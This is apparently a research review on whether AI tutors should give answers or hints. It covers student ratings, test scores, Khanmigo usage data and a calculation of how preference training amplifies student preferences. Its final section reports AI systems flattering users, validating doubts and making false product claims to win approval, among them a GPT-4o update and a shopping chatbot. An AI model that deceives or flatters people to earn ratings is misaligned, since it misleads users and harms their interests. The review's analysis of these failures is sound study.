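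The prompt-refinement tutor may have received higher ratings partly because it did some of the students' work. In the last lab session, students pasted in 17 of its 35 suggested prompts without revising them. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025) describes a similar tension among programming students who had to reflect on their work when they asked for AI hints. The versions that students found more satisfying tended to produce poorer reflections. The quality of a reflection is only an indirect measure of learning, though, since a student could write a poor one and still solve the next problem.

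### What people say after trying both

In the Python and robotics experiments, each student used and rated only one tutor. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) had 41 university instructors and teaching assistants try two chatbots for ten minutes each, in varying order. Each participant asked both chatbots for advice on the same problem from their own teaching. One chatbot was Socratic, and the other, which the researchers call "narrative", gave long lists of suggestions and examples.

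The instructors preferred the narrative chatbot by 21 to 13. Asked what they had learned that they would use in their next class, 18 credited the Socratic chatbot and 13 the narrative one. The rest had no clear favorite or credited both. On a three-point scale, the two chatbots got similar ratings for clarity, tone, validation and prompting reflection, but the narrative one scored higher for advice instructors could act on.

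Each of those majorities is small enough to be due to chance. Only 39% of the instructors gave matching answers about which chatbot they preferred and which had taught them something, and about a third would have matched even if the two answers were unrelated. An instructor's preference was therefore almost no help in guessing which chatbot they thought they had learned from.

The study can't show which chatbot taught more, because the researchers asked about learning but did not test it. The Socratic chatbot was also a version of Meta's Llama 2 that the researchers had trained further, while the narrative one was ChatGPT, so some instructors may have preferred the better model. One instructor with less than a year's experience said, "I just want it to give me the solution". Others felt overwhelmed by the lists from the narrative chatbot, which typically wrote over 1,700 words in a conversation.

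### Why 68% of students want direct help and 3% want the answer

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, asked 90 students and 50 educators whether a programming assistant should give direct help or indirect support such as hints. Among students, 68% chose direct help, compared with 38% of educators. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, surveyed 330 Chinese secondary-school students about math tutoring and seem to have found the opposite. Only 3.0% said they wanted a tutor to provide the correct answer when they were stuck, while 65.6% wanted hints.

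The wording accounts for part of this. The hint option in China read "Give me some hints so I can continue thinking", which gives a good reason to choose it. The alternative offered only the answer, which is of little use to someone who wants to understand the problem. A student who wanted a clear explanation with a worked example might call that "direct help" in one survey but not ask for "the correct answer" in the other.

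Ma and colleagues also asked about the maximum help an assistant should be allowed to give. The most common answer among students was a step-by-step plan, followed by example code. Students, like educators, rated requests for the AI to write code as the least valuable kind of question for learning. So many of the 68% probably wanted something more usable than a hint but didn't want the AI to do the assignment.

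The surveys also reached different people. In China, teachers passed on the invitations, and although the survey was anonymous, students may have been inclined to give answers their teachers would like. In an open question, 54.9% of the Chinese students wrote that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly, which resembles a classroom rule. Ma and colleagues recruited online and through personal contacts, mostly in the United States. More than half of their students had at most six months of programming experience, and beginners may find hints less useful because they can't yet carry out the step a hint points to.

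Students' preference for answers or hints also depends on the situation. A programming assignment usually has to run, and one mistake can stop the whole program, while a student practicing math can learn from a problem without finishing it. A student imagining a broken program the night before a deadline has good reason to choose direct help, but the same student might want hints when revising for an exam. Neither survey asked the same students about both situations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

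Across the surveys, students showed little interest in being questioned. Only 13.9% of the Chinese students wanted the tutor to ask what they had not understood. In Ma and colleagues' survey, Socratic questions and pseudo-code (an outline of a program in ordinary language) were the forms of indirect help that students liked least, and educators were not enthusiastic about them either. Grouping questions with hints would hide this reluctance. In the Python course's ratings, students also preferred a brief explanation to questions from a tutor that could see their code.

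Students also seem to like having some control over how much help they get. In Li and colleagues' survey, 52.4% of students said that if an AI tutor could detect that they were stuck, they would want small hints first and stronger help only as needed, while 24.2% would want help only when they asked. Both groups in the programming survey most often favored letting instructors set a maximum level of help and students choose within it. In *Towards SocratiCode* (2026), school students who helped design a programming tutor over four weeks preferred hints and several attempts over immediate solutions. One liked that the chatbot had asked whether they wanted a hint or preferred to work alone. But volunteers who help design a Socratic tutor are probably more patient with hints than most students.

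An open question is a useful check on surveys that ask students about hints directly. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 1,414 students described what they liked about their course's AI tools. The researchers placed only 2.0% of the answers under critical thinking, a theme that included getting hints and thinking before seeing the answer. By far the largest theme, at 33.0%, was better recall, comprehension and problem solving. Not all the tools withheld answers, and the largest theme also included "guided steps", so the 2.0% understates how many students valued guidance. Still, few students volunteered that they liked having to think for themselves first.

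### Feeling that one has learned

Students can dislike a tutor that they know is teaching them, but a more serious problem for ratings is that students can misjudge how much they have learned. The best-known demonstration of this predates AI tutors. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) found that physics students at Harvard learned more in active classes than in lectures but felt that they had learned less. Two of the researchers, Kelly Miller and Gregory Kestin, later worked on Harvard's AI tutor trial.

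Researchers randomly split a course into two groups. For one lesson, one group had an active class and the other had a lecture on the same material, and the groups swapped for the next topic. According to the researchers' account in TheScienceBreaker, *Are students learning as much as they think they are*, both versions used the same handout of about six problems and spent about ten minutes on each. In the active class, students worked on a problem in small groups for five minutes, and the teacher then explained the solution for five. In the lecture, the teacher explained the solution for all ten minutes.

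At the end, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture" and then took a 12-question test. Students in the active classes scored higher on the test but gave lower ratings. The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* adds that the researchers got the same results the following semester, and that almost 150 students took part in total. In interviews, students described the active classes as "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes.

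The Harvard experiment compared having a solution explained after attempting the problem with having it explained without an attempt. Students in the active class always heard the solution in the end, so the experiment does not show that withholding answers works. An AI tutor that asks students to attempt a problem and then explains the answer would be closer to the active class than a Socratic tutor would.

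Psychologists explain results like these with the misinterpreted-effort hypothesis. As *Familiar Strategies Feel Fluent* describes it, learners take effort as a sign that they are not learning, so they avoid some of the most effective ways to study because those feel harder at first.

Effort does not always lower perceived learning. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, another randomized trial in which students experienced both formats, medical students felt that they had learned more in the active session. The researchers suggest that students who have a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning. In *Dependence of learning outcomes in flipped and lecture classrooms on review questions*, students in a flipped class, who study the material before class and practice during it, believed they had learned more than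 students in the lecture section did, although exam scores were equal. Students can evidently overrate active methods too, perhaps because they have heard that those methods work.

### Perceived learning with a chatbot

Like the lecture at Harvard, an answer-giving tutor explains the whole solution smoothly before the student has tried. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested whether such a tutor also leaves students overconfident. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students at European universities, to an ordinary chatbot or one of three versions designed to make them think. One version gave guided hints, another had people explain the idea back to the chatbot, and the third presented them with contrasting answers. Everyone used their assigned chatbot to learn about an academic concept and then to solve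 a coin-weighing puzzle.

After the first task, people with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding 4.65 out of 5 but averaged 1.90 out of 3 on a written question about the concept. People who had to explain the concept back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. The difference in scores is in the same direction as the Harvard result, but it is weaker evidence because it could be due to chance.

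The result was clearer on the puzzle, where people with guided hints scored 1.14 SD higher than people with the ordinary chatbot when they had to explain the solution. With only about 21 people per group, the true effect is probably smaller. The three special versions also offered quizzes and summaries, which the ordinary chatbot lacked, so the hints may not explain the whole difference. Ratings of trust and of the general experience of using the chatbot did not differ clearly between the four versions. Only a very large difference would have been easy to detect in groups this small, but a developer who relied on these ratings would have had no reason to choose the hints.

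In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 58% of physics students agreed that getting help from a language model can give them a false sense of confidence, and 23% disagreed. Most of them thought this was more of a risk with a language model than with an instructor or teaching assistant. Yet 44% agreed that using language models benefits their learning overall, and 29% disagreed. Results are similar in other surveys, where about half of students say that chatbots improve their learning, according to Contractor and Reyes.

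Students who know about the risk may still not notice when it happens to them. In Turkey, students who had practiced with the answer-giving tutor did not notice that their exam scores were lower, and students in China overestimated how much it had helped them. But the American undergraduates whom Contractor and Reyes studied guessed their average gain from AI quite accurately. Their mild optimism happened to be justified because they had gained from it, whereas the same optimism would have been wrong in Turkey.

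### Where ratings and test scores agree

Setting the ratings beside the scores makes the disagreement look smaller than many of the headlines suggest:

| Experiment | Better rated | Higher scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school | Hint-based tutor | Hint-based tutor |
| Chinese university courses | Hint-based tutor | Hint-based tutor |
| Fence problems, Asher and colleagues | Socratic tutor | Socratic tutor, narrowly |
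| Teenagers in Brussels and Seville | Answer-giving tutor | No clear difference |
| Python course, Eastwood and colleagues | Direct explanations | No clear difference |
| Robotics course, Brender and colleagues | Prompt refinement | Socratic tutor, in one session of three |
| Concept and puzzle, Eleftheriou and colleagues | No clear difference | Guided hints, on the puzzle |

Students did not clearly prefer a tutor that clearly taught them less in any of these studies. The robotics course comes closest, but its learning result is not robust. The best evidence that students can prefer worse teaching still comes from studies of lectures.

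Ratings and scores agreed in the three experiments where the hint-based tutor gave a lot of help. The Turkish tutor told students whether their answers were right, the Chinese tutor supplied background knowledge, and the tutor for fence problems revealed the equation after six replies. Students could feel that they were making progress, which may also be why they found the Socratic fence tutor less draining than explanations. The tutors that did badly in the Python and robotics courses mostly asked questions. One exception to this pattern was the Python tutor that asked questions without seeing the code, which got good ratings.

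The wording of the rating also matters. "Helped me complete the tasks" favors the tutor that gets students through the tasks fastest, and students can answer it accurately without having learned anything. A question about learning is closer to what a school wants to know, but students have to guess how much they learned. In the robotics course, students rated the prompt-refinement tutor higher on the question about learning as well.

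Learners' ratings can rank two tutors correctly and still be badly wrong about how much either one teaches. The Turkish hint-based tutor, for example, got better ratings than textbook practice, but students who used it did no better on the exam.

Students may rate harder methods more highly as they get used to them. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that overall course evaluations had gone up in every Harvard course his group had converted to active learning. He was describing his own group's courses, and a large survey had less favorable results. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. The robotics students still rated the Socratic tutor lower after several weeks, though three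 lab sessions are much less practice than a full course.

Teachers can also explain the effort in advance. In TheScienceBreaker, the Harvard researchers advise teachers to "sell" active learning by telling students that the struggle is a sign of learning. The emails in the Chilean econometrics course similarly explained how to learn with a chatbot, and both ratings and exam grades rose. A hint-based tutor could explain, before its first question, why it asks questions instead of giving answers.

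## What learners choose and keep using

Usage records show what students do with a tutor, but not why. They show that students often leave hint-based tutors unused, and that they use many answer-giving tutors just as little. The most detailed records come from a two-year trial in Tennessee.

### Two years with Khanmigo

Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online lessons and exercises, released a hint-based tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial of Khanmigo from 2024 to 2026 in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, where Oreopoulos also helped run the NUMI trial. The students were behind in math and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in these sessions. The other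 grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other math software.

Khanmigo appeared in a chat window on the exercise page and would not give the answer. Students could type a message or click a ready-made one, such as a request for help one question at a time. In one example, a student finding the area of a triangle had entered 48 and explained it as 6 × 8. Khanmigo replied that this was the area of a rectangle and asked what to do next for a triangle.

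On the district's regular math test, students in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than students in the other grades. The difference was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be due to chance. In the second year, when students practiced nearly twice as long, it was 0.08 SD, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.16 SD. These are intention-to-treat estimates, so they include students who improved enough to leave the remedial sessions.

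Khan Academy seems to raise scores about as much without its AI tutor, Khanmigo, as with it. In the Tennessee trial, where students had Khanmigo, each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo had found gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used the time best. The comparison is loose because the interval for the Tennessee figure runs from about zero to 0.015, and no group in the trial used Khan Academy without the tutor. But for Khanmigo to have added much, a small number of conversations would have had to be remarkably effective.

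In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan argues for a larger figure from the same trial, 0.14 SD. He describes it as the result for students who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year. The researchers calculated it by dividing the second-year effect by the share of terms that students had spent in the sessions, about 61%, assuming that students benefited only while they attended. They did not compare the students who stayed all year separately. The 0.14 SD is a reasonable estimate of the effect of a full year, but it rests on the same evidence as the 0.08 SD and is no more certain. It also measures the effect of Khan Academy and Khanmigo together.

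### How often students asked for help

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched Khanmigo's message records to the exercises of 563 students. Of these students, 96% sent at least one message, which could be a click on a ready-made request. But the median student messaged Khanmigo on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. When students did message it in one of those sessions, they typically sent three messages.

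| What the student sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions, such as a number | 39.4% |
| A click on a ready-made request | 24.2% |
| A math question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort reply, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Jokes, small talk and other off-topic messages | 9.3% |

The 14.5% probably understates how much students were thinking. A student who types "48" may be guessing or may have just worked through the problem, and a tutor that asks short questions will get many short answers. The low rate at which conversations started is more informative.

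Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, writes that many students tried to get the answer out of Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it refused. That is plausible, but Oreopoulos and Low do not report students doing this. Requests for the answer were only part of the low-effort 12.6%, though a student who asked once and never returned would add very little to that share. Among students still attending the sessions, conversations stayed at about 2.6 a week through the second year, while practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes a week. If disappointed students had been steadily giving up, conversations should have fallen. Students may still have given up in their first few days, which would not show up in averages over a whole term.

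### Khan Academy's account and its redesign

Khan had acknowledged the low use before the trial came out. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he said in Chalkbeat's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared Khanmigo to a teacher who sits at the back of the room and waits for students to ask for help, which most won't do.

According to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. The Tennessee figure of 96% is much higher mainly because it counts anyone who sent at least one message during a year of supervised sessions. Khan Academy does not define "engage", and many of the students it counted presumably had no set time for using the tutor.

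After some readers took the "non-event" remark to mean that AI tutoring had failed, Khan replied in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that it applied only to the first version. He wrote that for students who engaged, Khanmigo had probed their reasoning and behaved like a human tutor. The problem, he wrote, was that students had to recognize that they needed help and know how to ask for it. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, told Chalkbeat, "Students aren't great at asking questions well."

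In the 2026 redesign, Khanmigo therefore appears automatically after a wrong answer and offers to work through the problem. According to Barshay, a student who asks for help before trying a problem now gets little more than a hint and some encouragement. Khan Academy tested the changes in some districts first and planned to have all its partner districts using the new version in the 2026–27 school year. Khan also plans to give students credit for redoing a missed problem with Khanmigo's help, counting it as one of five correct answers.

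These changes may well help students, but a reply that a student writes because of a pop-up window or for credit is weaker evidence of approval than one written unprompted.

### Whether withholding answers caused the low use

Students in Tennessee faced fairly small obstacles to asking for help. They could see when an answer was marked wrong, and they could click a ready-made request instead of phrasing a question. The median student still sent nothing in 83% of the sessions with a mistake. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy also made the chat window open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in use. Khan Academy's explanation is therefore probably incomplete. It may still be partly right, because students can know that an answer is wrong without knowing what they have misunderstood. Students who clicked a ready-made request also got a question back, which they then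 had to answer.

Some evidence suggests that withholding answers puts students off. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana who tried Khanmigo when it first came out, told Chalkbeat that students found it frustrating because it wouldn't give away the answer and because it sometimes made mistakes. Her account therefore doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers.

Students also ignore tools that give answers. Most did at Maryland, and about a third did in Contractor and Reyes's laboratory. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) reports that 60.8% of 11,406 college students tried an AI tutor during a semester. Those who tried it had a median of five sessions, and the number of users fell after an early peak.

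Younger children can be even harder to interest. A Stanford research center studied an AI tutor for literacy in two school districts that expected children to use it for two 30-minute sessions a week. Children averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Carly Robinson, one of the researchers, said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that children never came close to using the tutor enough for researchers to find out whether it worked.

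The best evidence on how much withholding answers affects use comes from two classroom experiments that randomly assigned the two designs, and their results conflict. In China, students used standard ChatGPT 12.9% more than the guided version. If the same were true in Tennessee, the median student would have used an answer-giving Khanmigo in about 19% of sessions with a mistake, rather than 17%. In Turkey, students with the hint-based tutor spent about two minutes longer in the chat per session than those with the answer-giving tutor. However, the Turkish students could use the tutor to check graded work, whereas the exercise software in Tennessee already marked answers, so students there had one less reason to open the chat.

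Motivation may have mattered more than the type of help. One student in Oreopoulos and Low's examples demanded the answer because the question had already been marked wrong and the student saw no point in redoing it. Credit for a corrected answer might help that student more than a better hint would. Students could also move on to the next exercise, and those who wanted help had an adult leading a small group in the same room.

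A trial could settle the question by giving some students Khanmigo and others the same chat window, in the same place on the page, with full solutions on request. It would also need to vary whether the tutor waits for a message or offers help after a mistake. If students dislike having to ask, they should ignore both tutors about equally often when the tutors wait for a message, and less often when the tutors offer help. If they dislike hints, they should use the answer-giving tutor far more in both cases. The fairest measure would be the share of mistakes after which students use the tutor at all, rather than the number of messages, because working through hints takes several messages and getting a solution takes one.

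### When students can remove the guardrail

In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied 885 students in a large introductory programming course in Australasia who completed at least one of three short tasks in a weekly lab. A tutor running on GPT-4o explained concepts and syntax, but a guardrail kept it from writing code. Once students had started a conversation, they could still get the full code by clicking "See Solution". The instructors had told them they were welcome to use any of the tool's features.

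Half the students never clicked the button, and 14% used it on all three tasks:

| Tasks on which the student asked for the solution | Share of students | Average exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73 |
| One | 18% | 72 |
| Two | 18% | 73 |
| All three | 14% | 66 |

Overall, students asked for the solution about a third of the time. They asked much more often when they had to write a function that tests for prime numbers (39%) or fix one that sums the cells around a grid position (38%) than when they had to fix one that looks for repeated values (17%). The bug in that last function needed only a small change to where a loop starts, so a hint may have been nearly as useful as the code. The same student can evidently be happy with a hint on one problem and want the solution to the next.

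The marks come from three supervised pen-and-paper exams. Students who asked for one or two solutions did about as well as those who asked for none, and only those who asked every time did clearly worse. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to ask every time. One lab worth 1% of the course grade can hardly have lowered anyone's exam average by seven marks, so weaker students probably asked more because they needed more help.

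Many students said they had looked at the solution because they were short of time, but their start dates only weakly support this explanation. About half of those who started on the last day used the solution button, as did about half of those who started several days earlier. Only the 54 students who started on the first day used it noticeably less (35%), and the differences between start dates could be due to chance. Students who start early can still be in a hurry if they have another assignment to finish.

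Students also clicked to see the code because they were stuck, wanted to check their own work, or were curious about what the model would write. One student asked the course not to "give us the option to be lazy". Among those who never clicked, some thought they would learn less if they saw the code, some found the hints sufficient, and others felt that looking would be cheating, even though the instructors allowed it.

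Students probably used the "See Solution" button more than they would have with a better hint-based tutor. The button received the problem description but the tutor did not, so students had to explain the task to the tutor. For the prime-number task, the instructions also told students to begin by asking the tutor to write the function, which it would refuse to do. However, students could also have got solutions from ChatGPT, which these records would not show. The results do show that many students will work with hints when the answer is one click away, at least on a low-stakes task that requires them to talk to the tutor first.

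### Study modes and other chatbots

Commercial study modes could provide the same kind of evidence on a far larger scale, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published how many users turn them on or keep them on. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) describes ChatGPT's version as a feature for students who want to use ChatGPT but don't want to cheat. Those students are probably unusually willing to accept hints, so even if most of them kept using the mode, that would reveal little about everyone else.

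Students may leave a school's tutor for an ordinary chatbot even if the school's tool gives answers. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) compared ChatGPT with a university's own chatbot, which was not a hint-based tutor. Among 116 people who had used both, 19% used ChatGPT several times a day, while the most common answer for the university's chatbot was several times a month (33%). If students leave a school's hint-based tutor for ChatGPT, habit or convenience may matter as much as the hints.

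Continued use also depends on how a course is organized. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) found that students used four optional, restricted course chatbots mostly near the end of the semester. They used a fifth, which was part of their weekly coursework, much more evenly through the semester. Conversations with it scored higher for engagement but lower for signs that students were trying to learn.

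### What students do with open chatbots

When students choose their own chatbot and use it unsupervised, many seem to use it to get homework done. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for up to 30 months. Students reported when they had first used AI, and the researchers compared changes in AI users' scores with changes in the scores of students who never used it. By June 2025, about 80% of the students were using AI.

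Six months or more after they started using AI, users' homework scores had risen by 18% of the average and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

The researchers had no chat logs, so they inferred how students used AI from how long homework took. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes per assignment, so the researchers classed AI users who finished faster as outsourcing their homework. They classed 58% of all AI users this way, and 81% of those who had used AI for more than five months. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI lost little or nothing on exams. They also scored higher on homework than students without AI, which suggests that they did use AI for it.

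The study is not randomized. Students chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that the two groups had almost identical scores until AI use began, and that only five students without AI ever had a drop as large as the average drop among AI users. These are good arguments that AI use did some harm, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. In math, it was 0.84 SD, more than four times the loss from GPT Base in Turkey, yet the time saved on homework was only 5–6% of students' weekly study time. The researchers suspect that students were also outsourcing other schoolwork, which would explain part of the difference.

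The comparison among AI users is even weaker. Students who kept spending an hour on each assignment had about average exam scores before they started using AI, but they may have had stricter parents or a better idea of how to learn with a chatbot. Making other students spend longer on homework might therefore not help. In the Chinese university experiment, extra minutes with standard ChatGPT were not associated with higher exam scores.

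Exam scores fell most among students who reported using AI the most. They fell by 30% among those who reported five hours or more a week, compared with 5% among those who reported up to an hour.

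## What preference training would learn from these signals

Developers can use ratings, choices and usage records to train an assistant as well as to evaluate it. Preference training makes the assistant more likely to give the kinds of replies that people approve of. Whether it would lead the assistant to give answers or hints depends on which signs of approval the developer collects, and from whom.

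### From comparisons to a changed assistant

Preference training usually starts with people picking the better of two replies to the same message. For the student stuck on x² − 5x + 6 = 0, one reply might give the full solution and the other a hint.

The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, do this for tutors' replies with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

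probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two replies with equal scores should each win half the time, and a reply that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Finally, the assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer updates the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant moves from the starting model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar process for ChatGPT with several reward signals, which cover whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The resulting behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

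People compare the tutors' replies before the student takes any test without help. At that point, nobody knows whether the student could solve x² − 7x + 12 = 0 alone, so the comparisons reflect at most a guess about what the student learned. More comparisons would help the reward model predict people's choices, but they would not add the missing test results.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses, using judgments made before the outcome of the advice was known. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the advice got worse, measured by whether people's choices met their needs and at what price. One shopping chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. The advice improved when the judges saw a simulated outcome before giving their verdict.

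Most of the judges were language models standing in for people, and advising someone on which course to take is different from teaching it. A correct worked solution is also not a lie, but like the false television advice, it pleases the user at once and harms them later.

### How a 68% preference could become 95% of replies

In Ma and colleagues' survey, 68% of students preferred direct help and 32% preferred indirect help such as hints. The students were describing what they wanted in general and did not compare actual replies, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose that students did choose direct help over a hint in 68 of every 100 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then implies a reward gap of

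d = ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75

Suppose also that the assistant can only give direct help, with probability p, or a hint. It started out giving direct help with probability p₀. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for the change from p₀ to p:

p·d − β·[p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The number β sets the size of the penalty, so a small β lets training change the assistant more. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

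p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × e^(d/β)

This is the two-reply case of a general result, in which the best policy is proportional to the starting policy times exp(reward/β). With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of direct help by about 4.5, so an even split becomes about 82 to 18. With β = 0.25, it multiplies them by about 20, and the same even split becomes 95 to 5. The assistant would match the students' 68 to 32 split only at β = 1.

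So preference training can turn a two-to-one majority into near-uniform behavior. The 32% who preferred hints would also get direct help 95% of the time, unless their messages showed that they wanted hints.

The result also depends on how often the assistant gave hints before training. An assistant that started out giving hints 90% of the time would give direct help in 33% of its replies after the same training at β = 0.5, and in 69% at β = 0.25. A company that trained a model to tutor and then trained it on students' choices could therefore undo much of the first training.

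But the same calculation with other people's preferences gives the opposite result. The table assumes an even split at the start:

| Whose preferences | Direct help or answer : hints or indirect help | Reward gap for direct help | Share of direct help at β = 0.5 | At β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Ma and colleagues' survey | 68 : 32 | 0.75 | 82% | 95% |
| Educators in the same survey | 38 : 62 | −0.49 | 27% | 12% |
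| Chinese students in Li and colleagues' survey | 10 : 217 | −3.08 | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

The rows show how strongly training can amplify a preference, including one that comes partly from a question's wording. They don't measure a difference between countries, because the two surveys described the help differently (see the section on ratings). The last row also counts only the students in Li and colleagues' survey who chose hints or the correct answer, not those who chose other options.

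Real replies also differ in length, tone and correctness, and a real reward model scores all of these together, so developers are unlikely to see exactly 82% or 95%.

### What comparisons of single replies would favor

A student comparing two replies in the middle of an assignment will probably pick the answer more often than the hint, because the answer is useful immediately, while the hint's value depends on the next few messages, which the student hasn't seen yet. Students used the "See Solution" button only about a third of the time, which is some evidence against this, though they had already talked to the tutor by then.

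Companies can collect such comparisons on a very large scale. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that users liked OpenAI's GPT-4o largely because it was trained on their choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT requested millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Those tests measured the model's abilities rather than users' learning, but this is another case in which approval rose with little gain in test scores.

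The result could be very different if teachers or other trained judges made the comparisons. Petukhova and Kochmar asked four people with at least a master's degree in computer science or language processing to compare tutors' replies to students' math mistakes. They generally preferred replies that guided the student step by step over replies that gave the solution, except when guidance had already failed. When one student worked out 6 times 9 + 2 as 99, the judges preferred a reply that asked for the student's first step over one that explained the order of operations.

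The best reward model that Petukhova and Kochmar trained for tutoring scored the judges' preferred reply higher in 74% of 414 pairs. A much larger general-purpose reward model did so in 64%, where guessing would get 50%. General-purpose reward models seem to capture some of what makes a good tutoring reply, but less than one trained for tutoring. Nobody tested whether students learned more from the replies that the judges preferred.

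Students and experts can also disagree about the same hints. Eastwood and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ahmed and colleagues in which students found Socratic hints less helpful, less accurate and more time-consuming than other feedback, while experts viewed them more favorably. A tutor trained on the experts' preferences would therefore differ from one trained on the students' preferences.

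### What ratings after a session would favor

Students have tended to rate hint-based tutors well when the hints gave a lot of help, and less well when the tutor mostly asked questions. Training on ratings like these would probably produce a tutor that keeps students from getting stuck by giving generous hints, and explains directly when hints aren't enough.

Training on user ratings might produce a good tutor, but it would also reward anything else that makes a session feel productive. The Turkish hint-based tutor, for example, got better ratings than textbook practice without raising exam scores. A tutor could also earn good ratings by praising a student's faulty reasoning.

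OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal for GPT-4o. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept the model from flattering users. The small share of users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

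In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. They flagged conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that were not really their own. In a typical case, a user asks what to say to a partner and accepts a complete script. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

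Approval was well below average where users had apparently acted on the AI's scripts or moral verdicts, often with signs of regret, but above average where they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings seem to reflect only the harm that users notice. Learning less from an answer-giving tutor is mostly harm that users don't notice, since the students in Turkey could not tell that it had happened.

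Training may not increase a behavior even when users rate it highly. Sharma and colleagues also took a standard model of people's preferences, wrote 360 test prompts that invited overly directive replies, and generated up to 32 replies to each. Choosing the reply that the preference model scored highest did not clearly raise or lower the rate of harmful replies. Companies train such models to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may offset some of what users' raw ratings favor. Training might likewise not make tutors give homework answers more often, but nobody appears to have run this test on tutoring.

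### What continued use would favor

In China, students used standard ChatGPT 12.9% more than the guided version, so training on total use would favor the answer-giving tutor. Training on minutes in the chat would have favored the hint-based tutor in Turkey. Training on the number of messages could favor the least helpful tutor, since students who don't get the help they need may keep writing.

*When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) found that after programming students sent a very confused message, the same problem came up again in 10.3% of cases with a direct answer and in 5.3% of cases without one. The study did not assign the types of reply at random, and harder questions may have led to more direct answers. Still, a company that counted every further message as a success would have rewarded the replies that more often left the problem unsolved.

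A student's decision to leave is easier to interpret, but only if the company can see where the student goes. In Eastwood and colleagues' Python experiment, 7 of the 30 students (23%) whose Socratic tutor could see their code also used another chatbot, compared with 9–15% in the other groups. The difference could easily be due to chance. Most students who gave a reason said that the tutor's guidance was inadequate, and a few said that they were going in circles. Training a tutor on whether students come back would discourage endless questions, which is probably right. It would also encourage the tutor to do students' homework, if that is what they leave to get.

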